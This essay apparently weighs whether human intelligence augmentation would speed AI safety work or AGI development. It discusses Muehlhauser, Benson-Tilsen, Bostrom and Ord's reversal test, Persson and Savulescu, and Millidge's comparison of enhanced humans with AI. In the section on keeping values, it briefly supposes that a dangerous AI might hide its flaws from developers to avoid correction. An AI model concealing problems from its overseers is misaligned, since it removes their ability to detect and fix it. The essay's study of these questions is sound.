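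Augmentation has a better chance of getting safety work finished first if AGI is far off. Suppose that without augmentation AGI would take 60 years and safety 70, and that augmented people start work after 25. For safety to come first, *a* has to be only about 1.3 times *b*. If augmentation makes safety work 2 times as fast (*a*) and AGI work 1.5 times as fast (*b*), safety arrives after 47.5 years and AGI about ten months later. Doubling both speeds would still leave AGI five years ahead.

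The numbers are only illustrations, since nobody knows *S* or *C*. The model also leaves out the possibility that smarter people would decide not to build AGI.

### Augmentation as a protective technology

Trying to make *a* larger than *b* is an example of differential technological development, a term Bostrom introduced in 2002 for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For example, he wanted vaccines and sensors to advance quickly and biological weapons to advance as slowly as possible. He also recommended intelligence augmentation, in a passage quoted in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024). He thought it could reduce many risks at once, because smarter societies would find it easier to enforce necessary rules.

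Augmentation is hard to place in this scheme. Unlike a vaccine, which protects against a particular disease, it speeds up whatever the smarter person works on. Nielsen has heard some people call brain-computer interfaces "obviously" protective, because they might put humans on a more equal footing with AI, and others call them obviously dangerous, because a company or government could use them to influence the wearer. Bostrom's 2002 list of protective technologies even included superintelligence, which few people worried about AI would put there now. Tomasik's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013) placed cognitive enhancement among the areas where it was unclear whether progress does more good than harm.

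### Whether IQ is what safety research lacks

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, considered the question in 2013. He called safe AGI "Friendly AI", as Yudkowsky did, and listed five considerations.

One possibility was that Friendly AI was so hard that only a large team of people with IQs above 200 could build it, while people with IQs of 130 to 170 could build an unfriendly AI by trial and error, given a few more decades and plenty of computing power. In that case, *S* in the model would be infinite without augmentation, and making people smarter would be necessary however much it sped up AI. Muehlhauser doubted this. He thought people in the 130 to 170 range could work out Friendly AI in 50 to 150 years if they worked on the right problems and weren't racing anyone. If they failed, he expected it to be because they lacked rationality and philosophical skill. He wasn't confident that either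 improves with IQ above about 140, because he knew too many very intelligent people with what he considered terrible ideas about what an AI should do.

Another possibility was to keep augmentation secret, so that only safety researchers could use it. This would raise *a* and leave *b* alone, but Muehlhauser thought it looked "awfully hard". He could imagine it working if the technique carried, say, a 10 per cent chance of cancer. A few people devoted to AI safety might accept that risk even if most AI researchers would not.

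He also considered whether smarter people would more often recognise the danger and act sensibly. He wasn't convinced this would help much, because of the same doubts about IQ and rationality. He accepted Shulman's suggestion that augmentation would make AI development depend more on its designers' understanding and less on hardware. That should favour safety, but he doubted the effect would be large enough to matter.

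He thought the most important consideration was that a powerful method would spread widely and speed up science and the economy in general. He leaned, "sadly", towards the view that a world with slower growth had a better chance of getting Friendly AI. He remembered being delighted by a piece of economic news and then realising that, on his own view, it was bad. He gave little explanation, but one possible reason is that growth pays for the computers that AI needs, while safety research in 2013 mostly needed a few people and a lot of time. His view was tentative. One of his readers had thought growth was harmful around the time of the 2012 American election, but a year later admitted to having no clue whether it was.

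Another reader suggested looking at reliability as well as speed, because a team may wrongly believe it has made AGI safe. If such a team is right half the time, there is still a 50 per cent chance of disaster even if it finishes first. If augmentation raised the share of correct claims from 50 to 90 per cent, that chance would fall to 10 per cent, even if nobody worked faster. Yudkowsky and Soares want something close to this from augmented researchers, but it depends on the quality that Muehlhauser doubted IQ would provide.

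A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2* (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification) made Muehlhauser's doubt more concrete. By a rough estimate, 11 million people have IQs above 145. Nearly all of them, including the mathematician Terence Tao, are not trying to reduce the risk from AI, although many must have heard of it by now. The commenter concluded that "strategic competence" has surprisingly little to do with intelligence.

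Very few highly intelligent people work on AI risk, which shows that a high IQ isn't enough to lead someone to it. But almost nobody with an average IQ works on it either. Suppose one in 20,000 highly intelligent people did, and one in ten million of everybody else. Both groups would appear to ignore the problem, even though a member of the first would be 500 times as likely to work on it. Finding out whether highly intelligent people are more likely to work on AI risk would require comparing the two shares.

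### Large training runs and new ideas

In 2025, Benson-Tilsen gave his reasons for thinking augmentation reduces the danger from AGI, and in 2026 he listed every reason he could think of that it might increase that danger. He considers many of the 2026 reasons false or exaggerated, though some give him "real pause". He also assumes that augmentation would be open to everyone, so he can't answer an objection by proposing to limit it to good people.

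He distinguishes between two kinds of AGI research. "Red" research uses large training runs to scale up ideas that already work, while "Blue" research looks for new ideas. He thinks Red research is more likely to set off an intelligence explosion at any given time, but Blue research does more to bring AGI closer in the long run.

Smarter people would speed up Blue research more directly than Red research, because Blue research still needs ideas that are hard to come up with. Red research also needs chips, electricity and money, which a higher IQ doesn't produce. Red research would still gain indirectly, because Red companies are rich enough to recruit augmented people and each success attracts more investment.

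Governments can find Red research fairly easily, since a large data centre uses a lot of power and gives off a lot of heat. Blue research needs only ordinary computers and people to talk to. Augmenting people while banning AI would therefore speed up the research that the ban is most likely to miss. Suppose that under a ban Blue research alone would reach AGI in 80 years. If augmented people start after 30 years and make it three times as fast, the remaining 50 years shrink to about 17, and AGI arrives in about year 47. The ban would still gain a lot of time, but about 33 years less than it would without augmentation.

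Safety research also needs difficult ideas, so it should benefit from smarter people. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen argued that it would benefit more than AI development, because good outcomes generally require more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but helping the patient requires knowing where to cut and what to do next. He also thinks, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that safety research can't rely on trial and error the way AI development can.

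In the second essay he gave reasons to expect the opposite. AI developers always have a half-working system to improve, and their ideas combine easily, since a new training method may work with dozens of existing designs. An idea in alignment is more often a discovery that a kind of solution can't work. He compares this to a famous unsolved problem in computer science, where researchers have proved that whole families of promising proofs must fail. Newcomers have to learn those results before they can look in the right place, so a hundred newcomers don't help a hundred times as much as one. Alignment may also depend more on patience, humility and a willingness to look for flaws in one's own ideas, none of which IQ measures well.

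He concludes that alignment benefits mainly from extremely intelligent people, while AI development also benefits from people who are only somewhat smarter. If he is right, embryo selection that adds four IQ points would mostly produce more competent engineers, who would be more useful to AI companies than to alignment research. Alignment would benefit most from large increases in intelligence, which nobody can yet produce.

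How far this applies depends on what alignment research turns out to involve. Many safety researchers now run experiments on existing models, and ordinary engineers can contribute to that work as easily as to AI development. Benson-Tilsen thinks researchers can learn little about AGI from such experiments. Someone who finds them more informative should expect *a* and *b* to be closer.

### Whether smarter people would decide not to build it

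Augmentation might also help by making people less willing to build AGI. AGI's supporters promise cures for disease, longer lives and cheap energy. Benson-Tilsen argues that if millions of unusually able people were already producing these things, there would be less reason to risk building AGI. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same argument in *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from *If Anyone Builds It*. The argument should persuade voters who mainly want cures. It is less likely to persuade a company that expects to own the AGI, or a government that fears a rival will get one.

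Smarter heads of AI companies might also see the danger sooner. Benson-Tilsen compares them to someone who understands exponential growth so well that the first thousand cases of a pandemic frighten her. He concedes that very smart people can talk themselves into false beliefs, especially when their income depends on it, but thinks this gets harder as a danger becomes more concrete. An AI researcher might find it harder to dismiss warnings from thousands of people who were clearly smarter and better informed than she was. But the head of a company who fully understands the danger may still build advanced AI if she thinks a more careless competitor would otherwise build it first.

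In his second essay, he notes that many intelligent young people already join AI companies despite years of public warnings, and that augmented children would hear the same warnings and be offered the same salaries. He also suspects that early users of augmentation would tend to ignore rules and overestimate new technology, and their children might pick up these attitudes.

Regulation could suffer as well, because much of the work doesn't get faster when a few people become smarter. Campaigners have to explain the danger to millions of people, most of whom would not be augmented and would need time to take it in, and governments have to negotiate. The model can include this by dividing the work of making AGI safe into research, which speeds up, and public persuasion, which does not. Suppose that safety research needs 20 years, persuasion another ten, and AGI 35. The safety work then finishes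 first, after 30 years. If augmentation doubles the speed of both safety and AGI research, the safety work takes 20 years, because persuasion still needs ten, and AGI arrives first, after 17.5.

Benson-Tilsen's general answer to such objections is that persuading people and building wise institutions are hard problems, so more brainpower should help with them too. That is reasonable, but a problem can be hard for reasons other than a shortage of clever people. For example, treaty negotiations can fail because the parties want different things, and cleverer diplomats on both sides don't change that.

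### The reversal test

Benson-Tilsen's shortest argument for augmentation, which draws on philosophy, is that making people more intelligent would probably make AGI safer. Making them less intelligent would not, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were exactly the best one.

The argument comes from Bostrom and Ord's *The Reversal Test* (2006). People often prefer whatever they already have. In one experiment, researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar and then offered to swap them. About 90 per cent kept what they had, although about half should have preferred the other gift. Bostrom and Ord suspected that the same bias affects opinions about enhancement. Under their test, anyone who thinks that raising and lowering some quantity would both be bad has to explain why its present value is better than the values near it. If they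 can't, their view may come from bias.

Bostrom and Ord discuss four ways to meet the test. Evolution might already have given people the best level of the trait, the burdens of changing it might outweigh the benefits, the risks might be too great, or there might be no moral reason to create better-off people instead of others. They argue that none of these succeeds against safe and affordable cognitive enhancement. On the first, for instance, they point out that evolution adapted human brains to a world without algebra, in which the food to run a larger brain was scarce.

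The test is weaker when applied to AGI. Someone who agrees with Muehlhauser about slow growth can consistently answer that a slightly less intelligent humanity might be safer, because it would take longer to build AGI. She may still think the idea horrible for other reasons. The harm caused by the change itself also matters more here. Bostrom and Ord point out that such harm happens once, while the benefits of enhancement are permanent. That reasoning fails if the harm includes a higher chance of extinction, because extinction would leave nobody to enjoy the benefits.

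Another difficulty, which Bostrom and Ord accept in a footnote, is that the test gives a less definite answer for large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain the best one. The test therefore supports a gain of 3 IQ points better than a gain of 50, but Benson-Tilsen expects small gains to help alignment least. Clarke (2016) argues that the test applies in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord believed, and that they overlooked a way of meeting it.

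Bostrom and Ord also give a stronger version of the argument. Suppose a chemical in the water supply is about to give everyone mild brain damage, and a permanent gene therapy would raise intelligence just enough to cancel it out. Surely people should take the therapy. Years later the chemical starts to disappear, so everyone will become smarter than before. Nobody would want to add more of the chemical to prevent this. Therefore, they argue, the therapy would also have been good if the chemical had never been in the water.

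This is persuasive about enhancement in general but less so about AGI. Most people would refuse to poison the water even if they thought higher intelligence was dangerous, because they object to poisoning people. Bostrom and Ord want a judgement about consequences alone, and it is hard to keep that objection from influencing it.

### The power to do harm

In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that cognitive enhancement could be dangerous even if it worked perfectly. Harming many people is easier than helping them to the same extent, and scientific progress keeps making such harm easier. Enhancement would speed up that progress, and a large population will always include a few people who want to do terrible things. Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good* quotes their warning about reaching the point where one person could destroy all life: "with cognitive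 enhancement by traditional means alone, we may soon be there."

In a large population, even very rare malice can make widespread ability dangerous. Suppose that one person in 100 million would destroy civilisation if they could, which comes to 80 people worldwide, and that one person in 1,000 has the ability. If ability and malice are unrelated, there is about an 8 per cent chance that at least one of the 80 has the ability. If augmentation gives the ability to one person in 100, the chance rises to 55 per cent.

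Persson and Savulescu therefore thought that moral enhancement, which would use drugs or genetic changes to make people behave better, was urgent. Critics replied that it can't come first. Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, points out that moral enhancement would require much scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement could speed up. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, also argue that the proposal threatens the development of moral enhancement. John Harris, in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, argues that moral enhancement must consist largely of cognitive enhancement, and he sees better thinking as the best defence against disaster. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, answered that better thinking is not enough by itself, and that ordinary moral education probably isn't either.

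The critics are right about the order, but this doesn't remove the danger. Persson and Savulescu start from the same fact as Benson-Tilsen, that harm is easier than help, but draw the opposite conclusion. Benson-Tilsen thinks extra brainpower mainly makes people better at helping, while Persson and Savulescu think it enables more people to do harm. Which conclusion fits depends on whether people can already do the harm in question. If making an engineered plague is still slightly too hard for most people who would want to, a little more ability could be disastrous. If AI companies can build dangerous AGI with the staff they have, augmentation adds less to the danger and may add more to the protection. Moral enhancement would also do little to stop a well-meaning team from making a mistake.

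### Whether augmented people would keep human values

Benson-Tilsen worries that augmentation would make people more capable without making them wiser. He compares this to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025) that creating a population of highly enhanced people would be harder to do safely than creating AGI.

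Millidge imagines an enhancement programme with a budget as large as present spending on data centres. If each enhanced child cost $100,000, roughly the price of IVF with a surrogate mother, a trillion dollars a year would pay for ten million children a year, about as many as are born in China each year. Everyone else would soon depend on the enhanced people's decisions, but humans have selfish drives, some are skilled at deception, and power tends to corrupt them.

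AI developers can also read an AI's written reasoning, control what it learns from, pause it, restore an earlier version and retrain it, none of which anyone can do to a person. Once they have one safe version, they can copy it. Every enhanced person would be different, and an experiment on how genes affect character would take about 20 years. Millidge asks what anyone would do if a tenth of the enhanced children grew up to be brilliant sociopaths. Imprisoning them for life would be monstrous, and nobody could restore them to an earlier version.

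The LessWrong user kh replied in *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, agreeing with Yudkowsky and Soares that modified humans would start much closer to human values than a newly invented mind. According to kh, augmented people would grow up in different families and countries, whereas one company can control every copy of an AI. They would need the same air and food as everyone else, which gives them a reason to keep the planet habitable. Change would also come slowly enough for governments to respond. A commenter added that a society could cope if one enhanced person in a hundred was a psychopath, because the other 99 could deal with that person.

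Much of this disagreement is about whether starting close to human values matters more than being able to correct mistakes. Retraining an AI helps only if its developers can tell that something is wrong, and an AI clever enough to be dangerous might hide the problem. But nobody has met a person with an IQ of 200 or more, so the claim that such a person would be much like other people is also a guess. Millidge's objections are strongest against his own mass programme and much weaker against a few thousand children whose parents chose them from ordinary embryos, because such selection produces people within the familiar range.

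Even good values may change. Millidge points out that most past societies would have considered today's values a disaster, so enhanced people might come to hold values that seem just as bad to people now. In reply, kh distinguishes a society that changes its mind by reflecting and learning from one that is replaced by something else. This distinction is worth keeping but hard to apply, because a society that has drifted into bad values will usually believe it got there by reflection.

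An emulated person would start from a particular human mind, as an augmented person does, but operators could pause the emulation, restore a backup or edit its loyalties, as they could with an AI. If it ran fast, its values could also drift over centuries of subjective time within a few calendar years. Operators could limit this drift by running the emulation more slowly and regularly comparing it with an earlier copy, but they would lose some of the speed that makes emulation attractive.

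### Unequal access

Even people who kept their values might use their abilities mainly for themselves, like the "sinister elite" that Vinge feared. Benson-Tilsen's second essay raises a less sinister possibility, that an early group of augmented people might form a close community, share the same blind spots and stop correcting one another. Others might trust them too much and let them build AGI because they sounded convincing.

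Bostrom and Ord also apply their test to unequal access. They ask whether, if it would be bad for only the rich to become smarter, it would be good for the rich to suffer slight brain damage. Few people would say so. They also ask whether it would have been better if nobody had learned to read until everyone could. These are good replies to someone who would ban a benefit merely because it is unequal, but they don't answer Vinge, who worried about domination. Literate elites did rule over people who couldn't read, sometimes for centuries. Bostrom and Ord also admit that the test works poorly for people of average welfare, because moving them up or down would increase inequality.

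In the discussion below *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, one participant gave a more practical reply. They expected genetic enhancement to spread gradually, with some parents using a lot of it, some a little and some none. The genes scientists can use also explain only part of anyone's intelligence, so the result would be a continuous range of people, with no clear gap between two castes.

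Whether selected children would form a visibly separate group depends on the size of the gain. If selection adds four IQ points and both groups have the usual spread of scores, a selected child would outscore a randomly chosen unselected child about 57 per cent of the time, and nobody could tell the groups apart in a classroom. A gain of 50 points raises the figure to 99 per cent. Gradual adoption could still fill the gap between the groups, but only if smaller gains became common before anyone could buy the large ones.

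Bostrom and Ord suggest offering enhancement through public health care at an affordable price. That would make a ruling caste less likely and give the majority more power to restrain a reckless minority. It would also lose the advantage that Muehlhauser saw in secrecy, because people who build AI would have the same access to enhancement as those who try to make it safe.
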